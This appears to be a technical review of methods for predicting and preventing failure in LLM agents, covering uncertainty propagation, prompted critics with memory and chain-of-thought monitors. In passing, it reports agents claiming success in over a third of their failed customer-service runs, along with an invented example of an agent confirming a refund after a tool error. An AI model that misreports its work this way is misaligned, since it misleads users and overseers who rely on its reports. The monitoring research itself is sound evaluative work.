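Coding tasks give better support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, half of the runs contained a switch, and confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. A command that changes a file has lasting effects, so an agent can't drop a bad approach as easily as a bad search. Kaddour and colleagues' coding assessors were mostly close to chance in mid-run, but they were separate agents reading another agent's partial record, on a different benchmark.

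### Restarting or stepping in

*Last Step Matters* then compared two ways of using confidence, with two models on the three research benchmarks. In the first, the agent paused to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80. In the second, the agent always finished its run. If its final confidence was below 90, it restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total.

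At a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy kept rising with each retry. The study's error rates may explain this. At the average failure rate, 62 of 100 runs would fail. A halfway alarm set at 90 would flag about 60 of them, but also about 33 of the 38 runs that would succeed. The same alarm at the end would flag about 47 failures and only 6 successes.

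One method revises a plan and the other starts over, so they differ in more than timing. A closer comparison would have been an agent that restarted at the halfway point, or one that made the same number of attempts and took the most common answer. Restarting also suits research because searching changes nothing, whereas an agent that has already sent an email or issued a refund can't simply start over.

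### Hard questions and failing runs

A monitor can have a high AUROC without distinguishing failed runs from successful runs of the same question. Suppose an agent attempts an easy question ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard one ten times and succeeds once. A monitor that gives every run of the easy question a 90% chance of success and every run of the hard one a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90, even though its scores can't be used to predict which attempts at either question will fail.

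*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) distinguishes, for software agents, between a task being difficult and a particular run failing. An estimate of difficulty helps an operator decide whether to attempt a task or which model to use, but to intervene in a run, the operator needs evidence that this particular run is going wrong.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent for simulated household tasks, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the eventual result. Its confidence became useful early in a run, without any loss in task success. However, almost all of the gain came from recognising sooner which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail.

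Some of the 0.85 in the research study could likewise come from recognising hard questions, because the figure pools all the questions. But difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. In GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, confidence five steps after the last switch still had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82 within each group of hard, medium and easy questions, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 just before the switch. The groups are coarse, so questions within each one still differ in difficulty.

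### Why step scores don't simply add up

The simplest way to turn step scores into a run score is to multiply them. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, the product is 36%. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that this can fail even when every step score is perfectly calibrated, because the scores don't capture how the steps depend on each other. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single coin flip lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails on that same flip, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

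Multiplying step confidences also penalizes long runs, whatever the individual scores are. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, a simulated household where failing agents tend to wander for a long time. The product of the model's step confidences had an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92, and ranking the runs by length alone gave 0.96. The paper defines its product with a correction for length, but random numbers could hardly have scored so high if the correction had been applied. On REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the product was no better than guessing.

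A long run is a warning sign of failure, but agents seem to give run length too little weight. Lin and colleagues asked an agent at each step to estimate its chance of finishing the task. On ALFWorld, with Qwen3.5-9B, the estimates were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over steps 41 to 50. Most runs that last that long are failing, but the agent's estimates did not fall to match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering questions that need several look-ups, was 25 points too high early in its runs and 61 points too high late, though only 13 estimates came from the late steps.

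A monitor therefore has to outperform a step counter before we can conclude that its other signals are useful. The counter may use only the number of steps taken so far. The final length of a run isn't known during the run, and it partly reveals the outcome, because failing agents often run until they hit the limit.

### UProp and inherited uncertainty

Several monitors try to account for how each step depends on earlier ones. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty of a decision into two parts. The intrinsic part is how unsure the model is about what to do now, given everything it has already done. The inherited part comes from earlier decisions that could have gone differently. For example, if an agent picks one of three plausible files at random and then edits it with complete confidence, the edit has low intrinsic uncertainty but high inherited uncertainty.

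UProp estimates both parts by sampling. It runs the task ten times, and at every step of each run it draws ten possible decisions and follows one. The spread of the ten decisions gives the intrinsic part. In theory, the inherited part measures how much the current decision depends on each earlier one. Computing this exactly would require sampling every combination of decisions, so Duan and colleagues use an approximation. The current decision cancels out of their final formula, which measures only how much the text of the alternatives at each earlier step differed from the decision the agent took. UProp therefore counts doubtful earlier decisions whether or not they affected later ones.

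The researchers compared UProp with seven established uncertainty measures, which they computed at each step of the same samples and averaged over the run. On operating-system tasks, UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of the seven. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts, it scored 0.628 against 0.593. The models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

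Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 on the operating-system tasks, which suggests that the inherited part matters. But the reduced version averaged 0.718, below the 0.748 of a baseline that averages the same kind of entropy. The reduced version and the baseline should be nearly the same measure, so the test probably exaggerates the value of the inherited part.

UProp also takes a lot of sampling, about 3,000 decisions for a 30-step task. That rules it out for monitoring a single live run, and the paper lists the delay from sampling as a limitation.

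### TRACER and the worst steps of a run

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the observation that one bad moment can sink an otherwise smooth conversation. Their monitor computes four warning signs in customer-service runs:

- how improbable the model found its own words, leaving out common words and numbers
- how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one
- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the agent's call
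- how far the customer's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message

TRACER multiplies the last three by adjustable weights and takes the largest of the four as the risk of the step. It then scores the run from its riskiest steps. If $r_{(1)}$ is the highest step risk, $r_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on, the score is

$$(1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)} + w\,r_{(1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of steps that count and $w$, between 0 and 1, sets the extra weight of the single worst one.

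In an invented example, an agent looks up a booking (risk 0.2), calls the refund tool and gets an unexpected error (0.9), then fluently and confidently tells the passenger that the refund is done (0.1). Its average risk is 0.4. A second agent is mildly unsure throughout, with a risk of 0.4 at each of its three steps, so it has the same average. With $K = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the first run scores 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.725, and the second still scores 0.4. In a longer run, a single risky step has less effect on the average. If the first agent had taken 30 steps with a risk of 0.1 at all but the bad one, its average would have been 0.13.

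Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau2-bench. They compared it with two kinds of entropy, the model's own reported confidence, and SAUP, an earlier method of propagating uncertainty. TRACER ranked failures best in all nine combinations of model and task domain, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 and averaged 0.11.

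Taking the largest of the four warning signs at each step worked better than adding them together, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03. So most of the lead seems to come from watching for repetition and mismatches at all, rather than from how the signs are combined.

The claim that TRACER warns early needs more caution. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run in 97% of failed shop tasks, compared with 66% for the best rival. These percentages cover only failed runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would score 100%. TRACER's AUROC on those tasks was 0.67, so it must have raised alarms in many successful runs too.

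Looking for the worst step works better in customer service, where a wrong refund stays wrong, than in research. In the headmaster run, for example, the worst step was a search that did no harm.

### Relational propagation

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to pass uncertainty only between related steps. Their monitor, RUPA, represents a run as a network in which each instruction, agent step and tool result is a point. It links the current step to earlier ones within a window of five, and finds these links by comparing the texts and looking for cue words. For example, "therefore" suggests that a step continues an earlier one, "instead" suggests an alternative, and "timeout" in a tool result marks a failure that the next step should deal with.

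Each point has its own uncertainty, which is entropy for the agent's steps and reflects errors, empty replies and contradictions for tool results. RUPA then adds the uncertainty that comes through the point's links. A link to a repeated action has a strength of 0.95, a link to failed feedback 0.85, an alternative branch 0.45 and a merely preceding step 0.35. Strength falls by a fifth for each further step back. Before a final adjustment for the type of link, a near-copy of the current action two steps earlier would count for 0.76, more than twice as much as an ordinary step just before the current one. RUPA derives the adjustment from past runs and doesn't need their outcomes.

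The comparison covered six open models on tau2-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, but its lead over the next-best method was small, from 0.01 for GPT-oss-120B to 0.05 for Qwen3.5-27B. Another method did better in four of the 18 model-benchmark combinations. The largest gap was for GPT-oss-120B on tau2-bench, where UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577.

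The links seem to help somewhat. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the full monitor scored 0.718, compared with 0.678 for a version without the network and 0.681 for a version with random links. RUPA also still outperformed the competing methods when given only the first part of MiniMax's runs on GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2.

### Two opposite results for stated confidence

Ma and colleagues justify their network partly with a preliminary test in which a model's stated confidence was useless for predicting failure. This seems to contradict the 0.85 from deep research. The table compares the main results.

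| Study | Task | Model | Confidence used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Step Matters* | Web research | Qwen3.5-27B | Last score of the run | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| *Last Step Matters* | Command-line work | Qwen3.5-27B | Last score of the run | 0.85 |
| Ma and colleagues | Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B | Not specified | 0.49 and 0.52 |
| Tayebati and colleagues | Customer service | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | Scores combined over the run | 0.29 to 0.68 |
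| Lin and colleagues | Questions needing several look-ups | Qwen2.5-32B | Forecasts from all steps, pooled | 0.59 |

The model can't be the reason, because Qwen3.5-27B produced both the best and nearly the worst figures.

The task probably matters most. By the end of a research run, the agent's own record shows whether it has found a candidate that fits the clues. A customer-service agent often gets no such sign. If it misreads the airline's rules and refunds the wrong passenger, the tool still reports that the refund went through. Advani's agents claimed success in over a third of their failures on the same benchmark. The results of Tayebati and colleagues, who used different models, are consistent with this, since reported confidence averaged 0.51 across their nine combinations.

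The timing of the model's score also matters. In the research study, averaging the confidence scores over the run instead of taking the last one lowers the mean AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.71. *Last Step Matters* also cites a test on ALFWorld where the final score reached 0.913 and the average 0.783. If Ma and colleagues averaged their scores, this could account for a drop of roughly 0.13, but the whole gap is more than 0.3.

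The prompts may also differ. The research agents had instructions to lower their score for vague queries, repeated results, unverified guesses and searches similar to ones that had already failed. Ma and colleagues don't give the wording of their prompt.

The paper's preliminary test is also unreliable on its own. Random scores should give an AUROC near 0.50 but got 0.441 on the airline tasks, so chance alone could move a result by about 0.06. The probability that the model assigned to its own text got 0.205, which the paper describes as close to guessing. An AUROC that low means the ranking was informative but reversed, and flipping it would give 0.795. In the paper's main results, the same measure scored 0.547 with the same model on the same benchmark.

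Ma and colleagues left stated confidence out of their main comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA scored 0.594 with Qwen3.5-27B. In the other study, the same model's final stated confidence scored 0.851 on that benchmark. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the agents and runs differed. But the gap is far larger than RUPA's lead over any rival, which suggests that asking the model for its confidence at the end may be the baseline other methods need to beat when the agent can see the result of its work.

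### Whether monitors that use evidence escape the problem

*Last Step Matters* did not test monitors that compare uncertainty with evidence, such as Sun and colleagues' DS-MCM, which flags a step when the agent is more or less sure than its search results warrant. These monitors may well be unreliable too. One of DS-MCM's two inputs is the average entropy of the agent's reasoning, and entropy was among the signals that failed halfway through a run on closely related questions. Path switching should also affect any monitor that judges a step by itself. An alarm may correctly flag a bad search but be a poor predictor of the run's result, because the agent was about to try something else.

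Comparing the agent's uncertainty with how much the search results agree could still add information to uncertainty alone. High entropy may be harmless when the results are scattered and a bad sign when they agree, in which case the two would cancel out in the AUROC of entropy. The study's combined classifiers couldn't have found this pattern, because all five of their inputs described the agent, not the evidence.

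In a small experiment in the study's appendix, a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to a given point and judged the risk of failure from behaviour such as repeated failed searches. The results are somewhat encouraging. The table compares GLM-5.1's AUROC with that of the agent's stated confidence.

| Share of the run completed | Outside monitor | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
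| 10% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The outside monitor was better than the agent's own confidence at every point except the end. The monitor is also a prompted critic, instructed to look at what the searches returned. An AUROC of 0.68 is still too low to justify interrupting many runs. Hard questions also produce more failed searches, so part of the signal may again reflect question difficulty.

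Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, proposes adjusting the confidence carried from step to step by how strongly the agent expected each tool result. Before each tool call, the monitor would use the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely the agent thinks each kind of result is, such as a success, an error or an empty reply. It would then multiply the carried confidence by the probability the agent gave to the kind of result that arrived. Suppose the carried confidence starts at 0.8, and the monitor averages the adjusted value with the current step's own confidence of 0.9. If the tool returns a success that the agent thought 90% likely, the new confidence is 0.81. If it returns an error that the agent thought 5% likely, the new confidence is 0.47, even though the step's own confidence is still 0.9. This is a thesis proposal, and Mao has so far tested only the underlying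 method, on reasoning problems without tools.

The existing results for DS-MCM are compatible with a weak alarm. Without its memory of past cases, DS-MCM did no better than a critic that ran at every step. The alarm may not need to predict the final result, since it is meant to pick steps where advice would help. A well-timed hint could save the agent a few wasted searches even in a run that was going to succeed. Measuring the alarm's AUROC at each tenth of the run, over repeated attempts at the same questions, would show whether it detects failing runs.

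## Adding memory, separate roles and required evidence to a prompted critic

Without its memory of past cases, Sun and colleagues' DS-MCM did no better than a plain critic. But developers can give a critic memory without an uncertainty alarm by putting past cases directly into its prompt. They can also divide its work among several prompts, or require it to quote evidence for its verdict. In all of these designs, a prompted model still makes the judgment, and only what it reads or has to report changes.

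### How the Critic Experience Bank works

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) added a memory to a critic that scores each action before the agent takes it. The score is the probability that the action will advance the task. The critic can't see the result of the action yet, so the Critic Experience Bank (CEB) shows it how similar actions turned out in earlier runs.

The bank starts empty. When a run ends, the same language model that serves as agent and critic reads the whole run and labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and each step gets the majority label. No person has to label steps or know whether the run succeeded. Labelling is easier than the critic's job because the labeller can see what came later. For example, if the agent clicked a button, went back and tried another, the first click was probably a mistake.

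For each step, the bank stores the task, a summary of what the agent could see, the action, a summary of what happened next, the label, and the probability the critic gave beforehand. The critic can therefore see its own past errors, such as a probability of 0.9 for a step that turned out unproductive.

When the agent proposes an action, CEB retrieves the two productive and two unproductive stored steps with the most similar wording. It measures similarity with TF-IDF, a standard text-matching method that gives more weight to rare words. For example, if an agent proposes clicking "Continue" on an airline's booking page, CEB might find two such clicks that led to the payment page and two that led to an error because the travel date was missing. The critic can then check whether the current page has a travel date.

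The critic reads these cases along with the task, the current page, the run so far, and a note if the agent is repeating one of its last three actions. Its prompt includes instructions to give more weight to cases that resemble the current situation and to recalibrate from its own record. The critic then writes a number between 0 and 1. This is still verbal confidence, since no formula computes the number from the cases, but the critic has examples to base it on.

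### Results in twelve settings

Zeng and colleagues tested CEB with three models on four benchmarks: Mind2Web (recorded web tasks), Mind2Web-Live (tasks on live websites), AMEX (phone apps) and InterCode-Bash (command-line tasks). They compared it with six other methods that need no training. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best of the six, followed by CEB's.

| Model | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
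|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.342, 0.319 | 0.254, 0.254 | 0.279, 0.192 | 0.392, 0.181 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.205, 0.176 | 0.301, 0.171 | 0.199, 0.183 | 0.338, 0.254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.220, 0.161 | 0.271, 0.196 | 0.283, 0.195 | 0.400, 0.215 |

CEB had the lowest error in eleven settings and tied for lowest in the twelfth. The largest reduction in error was 53.8%, for GPT-4.1 on command-line tasks, and the smallest was 6.7%. CEB also had the highest AUROC in all twelve settings, between 0.64 and 0.78, although its lead ranged from 0.007 to 0.156.

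Some of the baselines were weak. In all six web settings, the best-calibrated baseline was PRO, which derives its confidence from the probabilities of five sampled answers. With GPT-5.4 on live websites, PRO's ECE and Brier score were both 0.30. If 30% of actions are productive, a monitor would score about the same by giving every action a probability near zero. PRO also generated its own actions, so it and CEB did not score the same steps. The comparison behind the 53.8% reduction avoids this problem because its baseline prompted the same model about the same actions.

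CEB's probabilities are also still poor in absolute terms. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, 19% of the steps counted as productive, and predicting 19% for every step would give a Brier score of 0.156, better than CEB's 0.206. Always predicting a setting's share of productive steps would match or beat CEB's Brier score in eleven of the twelve settings, though unlike CEB it couldn't rank the steps.

The labels used for scoring explain part of this. Mind2Web counts a step as productive only if it matches what a person did in the recording, so harmless detours and other valid routes count as failures. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps more leniently, CEB still had the highest AUROC in every setting. For GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, CEB's AUROC rose from 0.704 to 0.835 and its ECE fell to 0.076. But the model that relabelled the steps did much the same task as the model that labels the bank,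 and their labels may agree partly because the two have similar biases.

### What the memory adds

The fairest test of the memory compares the same critic with and without it. The table shows this comparison for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web. It also includes one of the six competing methods, a critic that reasons step by step before giving its confidence.

| Critic | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rival | 0.459 | 0.596 |
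| CEB's critic without the bank | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| With productive cases only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| With random cases | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Full CEB | 0.176 | 0.704 |

CEB's AUROC is 0.108 higher than the rival's, but the bank accounts for only 0.032 of this. The rest must come from other differences between the two critics, such as their prompts.

The bank improved calibration more. Random cases from the bank provided about 70% of that improvement, so the critic may benefit mainly from a reminder that plausible actions often fail. Productive cases alone did not improve the ranking. This fits with self-confirmation, since counterexamples help a critic already biased toward approval more than further successes do.

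The automatic labels worked fairly well. When Zeng and colleagues replaced them with the benchmark's own labels, the ECE fell slightly on Mind2Web, from 0.176 to 0.169, and more on AMEX, from 0.183 to 0.154. The labeller can still make mistakes that mislead the critic. Its prompt for web tasks includes the agent's reason for each action and treats a retry as a sign that the earlier step was unproductive. If an agent confidently takes a wrong path and never backtracks, the labeller could mark those steps as productive, and the critic would then see them as good precedents.

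The practical gain also looks modest so far. Zeng and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects the three steps the critic rates least reliable in each Mind2Web task. With CEB selecting the steps, 23.7% of tasks would succeed, compared with 22.6% for the step-by-step method and 34.9% for perfect selection.

### Four roles in MetaCrit

*Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, a system that divides the work among four prompts to the same model. A generator answers the question. A monitor questions whether the answer is valid and complete, but may not rewrite it. A control agent then weighs arguments for and against the answer and writes a critique. A synthesiser keeps the claims the others agree on, settles contradictions and writes the final answer.

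Every question goes through all four steps. The monitor is meant to find little wrong with a sound answer, so that the later steps leave it mostly unchanged. Because each role is a separate call, the monitor receives the answer as someone else's text, much as in a fresh-context review.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 70.4%, and the best competing method, Multi-Expert Prompting, in which the model plays several experts within one call, scored 89.4%. On CIAR, a set of 50 questions with misleading premises, MetaCrit scored 84% and Multi-Expert Prompting 82%, a difference of one question. Newer models have less to gain on TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3% unaided and 98.8% with MetaCrit.

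To test whether a simple instruction would do as well, Hou and colleagues added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight rival methods. All eight got worse on TruthfulQA. Step-by-step prompting fell to 60.2%, Multi-Expert Prompting to 27.7%, and Self-Refine from 75.9% to 18.2%. On CIAR, six got worse and two did not change. Hou and colleagues conclude that critique works when a separate agent reviews a finished answer, but does harm when it is part of writing the answer.

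The experiment doesn't establish this, because the wording changed along with the placement. The added sentence hints that the question may be a trick, just as a prompt to "find problems" implies that there are some, but it doesn't ask the model to check anything. A model could respond to the hint by refusing to commit to an answer. A better test would put the monitor's actual instructions into the single prompt and give the added sentence to a separate monitor. Hou and colleagues also took several of the original scores, including the three above, from an earlier paper, so part of each drop could come from differences between the two sets of runs.

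### Separate roles or extra calls

MetaCrit makes four calls per question and Multi-Expert Prompting makes one, but the difference in computation is smaller, at about 4,000 tokens compared with 3,200. Extra calls alone don't seem to be enough, since self-consistency, which draws several answers and combines them without critique, got only 77.1% on TruthfulQA.

Removing the monitor lowered MetaCrit's score to 75.3%, and removing the control agent lowered it to 76.6%. But each removal took away a call as well as a role. MetaCrit wasn't compared with a four-call version in which every reviewer gets the same general instruction to improve the answer. If that version also reached 94%, the roles would be unnecessary.

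*Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its system, a reasoner solves a problem, a monitor reports the first suspicious step, and a controller accepts the answer, repairs it or orders a new attempt. It also has a memory of lessons from earlier problems. The paper tests the roles and the memory separately on two sets of maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

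| Version | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, TheoremQA | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 72.7 | 44.0 | 84.4 | 54.3 |
| Self-consistency | 78.9 | 46.9 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| Separate roles only | 79.2 | 47.4 | 91.3 | 59.6 |
| Memory only | 80.5 | 50.5 | 90.8 | 59.8 |
| Roles and memory | 85.1 | 56.0 | 93.1 | 64.9 |

For GPT-4o-mini, separate roles did no better than sampling more answers. For Qwen3-8B, they did 3 to 4 points better, so extra sampling can't explain all of their benefit. The memory helped about as much as the roles, and the two together did best. The full system also used fewer tokens than self-consistency (1,631 per problem versus 3,200 with GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500).

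Like CEB, this memory doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Zhuang and colleagues draw lessons from problems where the controller accepted the first attempt, which they treat as successes, and from problems where it still called for a restart after the last attempt. A wrong answer that the controller accepted on the first attempt would therefore count as a success.

### Monitors that must quote evidence

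Another way to constrain a critic is to make it support its verdict. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, using models given misleading hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Their monitor read each model's reasoning and looked for misbehaviour, including relying on the hint.

The MoME system has a monitor work through a checklist of eight kinds of misbehaviour. For each problem it finds, the monitor must give a category, a severity and exact quotes. It also writes a short rationale and gives a confidence level. A person can then check the quotes without rereading all the reasoning.

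A monitor can quote the reasoning accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one case, the question came with metadata naming C as the answer. The model wrote "Maybe the metadata is wrong" and kept its own answer, B, but the monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata.

Yang and colleagues don't show whether requiring evidence makes monitors more accurate. Their baseline prompt already asks for categories and quotes, and their final comparison covers only monitors that use the MoME prompt. The best of these was a small Qwen model with additional training on the task, so its lead doesn't come from the prompt alone.

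Their scoring method is also flawed. They don't count the cases that a monitor got wrong. Instead, they multiply overall rates. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of all outputs and a share $c$ followed the hint, they estimate

$$\text{missed} = (1-f)\,c, \qquad \text{false alarms} = f\,(1-c)$$

This assumes that flags are unrelated to misbehaviour, but a test of a monitor should measure whether they are related. Suppose 20% of outputs followed the hint and a perfect monitor flagged exactly those. The formulas would give it 16% missed cases and 16% false alarms. Its effectiveness score, the harmonic mean of one minus each rate, would be 0.84, which is lower than the 0.89 for a monitor that never flagged anything.

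The finding that monitors flag too many outputs is sound. For Qwen3-14B, false alarms made up an estimated 54.7% of all outputs, so by this formula the monitor must have flagged at least that share. Larger models switched to the hinted answer only about a fifth of the time.

### A second baseline called LLM-as-Critic

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) presents a monitor that reads a model's reasoning step by step as the model writes it and stops the model at the first error. The monitor is also a prompted model, and its prompt defines six kinds of error, including misreading the problem, faulty logic, miscalculation and going in circles. The monitor must name the error, quote it, state its confidence and explain the problem in at most 50 words. It must judge only the newest step and must not treat open speculation as an error.

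On 600 flawed pieces of reasoning, the monitor, running on Gemini-3-Flash, found the exact step of the first error 92% of the time. One of the baselines, LLM-as-Critic, did so 53.5% of the time. It shares its name with the one in the DS-MCM study but has little else in common with it.

| | In the DS-MCM study | In Wang and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Improve a search agent's answers | Find the first error in written reasoning |
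| Critic's model | Not named | GPT-4o, August 2024 version |
| Critic's job | Find errors in each step and suggest corrections | Find factual errors |
| New method's model | Qwen3-30B | Gemini-3-Flash |
| What only the new method had | Lessons from 500 past runs | Definitions of the six error types |
| New method's lead | 4 to 6 points on average | 38.5 points |

The second baseline's prompt doesn't suit its task. Wang and colleagues took it from a study of hallucinations, and it instructs GPT-4o to act as a strict fact-checker of a question and its answer. It doesn't mention logic or arithmetic, and the critic found 3% of the logical errors and 31% of the miscalculations. The critic also often received just the reasoning so far as the "answer", which may look wrong because it is unfinished. This could be one reason the critic flagged 84% and 91% of the correct reasoning in two other tests,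 where the new monitor flagged 2% and 6%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a much better baseline, with the same instructions and output format as their monitor but without the error types. The table shows how often each version found the first error.

| Model | Plain critic | With error types | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 89.7% | 16.7 |
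| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.8% | 81.0% | 26.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 59.3% | 92.0% | 32.7 |

With the Qwen model, a plain critic with a suitable prompt came within 1.5 points of the full monitor and beat the GPT-4o fact-checker by 35 points. If Wang and colleagues had used Qwen for their main result and reported only the fact-checker as a baseline, nearly all of the monitor's apparent advantage would have come from the weakness of that baseline. But with Gemini, the error types account for most of the monitor's lead.

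Even that gain may not reflect better detection. The human annotators used the same six types when they marked the first error in each piece of reasoning, so the full monitor had their definition of an error in its prompt. Naagarajan and Streif's judge improved in the same way once its prompt defined the decisive step.

### What a fair baseline needs

A fair baseline uses the same model as the new method. It should also receive the same parts of the run, including tool results, and the same rules for what counts as an error. Without those rules, the critic may lose points for failing to apply a definition it was never given.

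The two methods should also use the same number of calls and a similar number of tokens. CEB makes five labelling passes after each run, so its baseline could use the same amount of computation to score each action several times independently and average the scores. The equivalent baseline for MetaCrit is the four-call version without separate roles.

Researchers should put the same effort into tuning each prompt, and tune on tasks they don't use for testing. Zeng and colleagues tried several numbers of retrieved cases on Mind2Web, which was also one of their main tests. This probably improved CEB's reported results very little, because its ECE stayed between 0.169 and 0.182 for every number they tried. A poor critic prompt can worsen results by far more than that, as the GPT-4o fact-checker shows.

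Access to past outcomes is the hardest condition to match, because a plain critic that read the same records in the same way would be the new method. Researchers can instead let the plain critic use the same information in a simpler way. For CEB, they could use the bank's labels to rescale the plain critic's scores, as Kaddour and colleagues did with known outcomes for coding agents. This would correct general overconfidence without retrieving any cases. If the rescaled critic were as well calibrated as CEB, the bank's remaining advantage would be its slightly better ranking.

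A developer who already has a critic with an untuned prompt can compare it with a new system to learn how much the new system would improve on it. But this comparison can't show whether the improvement comes from the memory, the separate roles or the required evidence.

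## What happens when an agent acts on a critic's warning

Even an accurate critic can make an agent less successful by interrupting runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues studied this problem in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (February 2026). Instead of prompting a critic, they trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict failure. It raised alarms but gave no advice, so the study mainly tests what better detection alone can achieve.

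### Undoing an action or adding a warning

The critic estimated the chance that each of the agent's actions would lead to failure, and it raised an alarm if the estimate was high enough. The researchers tried two responses to an alarm. In one, the system undid the agent's last action and had the agent choose again. In the other, it kept the action and told the agent, in an added message, that the critic predicted a possible failure and that it should reconsider.

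Three agents each attempted 30 tasks from GAIA, 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, and 100 questions from HotPotQA, which need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They attempted every task three times, and the table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Undoing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
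| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | – |

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. When its warnings triggered an undo, MiniMax's score on HotPotQA fell by 26 points and GLM's did not change. Calibrating the critic's scores first gave broadly similar results.

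Much of MiniMax's loss came from runs that never produced an answer, which rose from 3% to 46% on HotPotQA. A Qwen run shows how this can happen. The agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Without the critic, it answered correctly at once, but with the critic, it responded to an alarm by searching, the search triggered another alarm, and it used up its 18 steps without answering.

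Undoing did slightly better than warning on HotPotQA and slightly worse on ALFWorld. The differences are too small to show which method is better, since the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more on HotPotQA and 4 or more on ALFWorld.

### Recovery, disruption and the break-even rate

Comparing each task's outcome with and without the critic shows why the same critic can help or harm. The outcomes below are from one set of 100 HotPotQA runs by Qwen.

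| | Succeeds with critic | Fails with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without critic | 47 | 11 |
| Fails without critic | 7 | 35 |

The critic saved seven runs and spoiled eleven, so the number of successes fell from 58 to 54.

Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that succeed with it, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that fail with it. As when a model reviews its own answers, the change in success is the failures fixed minus the successes spoiled:

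$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Here $p$ is 0.42, $r$ is 7/42 and $d$ is 11/58, which gives the observed loss of 4 points. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even failure rate:

$$p^{*} = \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The critic helps only if the agent's failure rate exceeds $p^{*}$. In the example, $p^{*}$ is 53%, but the agent failed 42% of the time.

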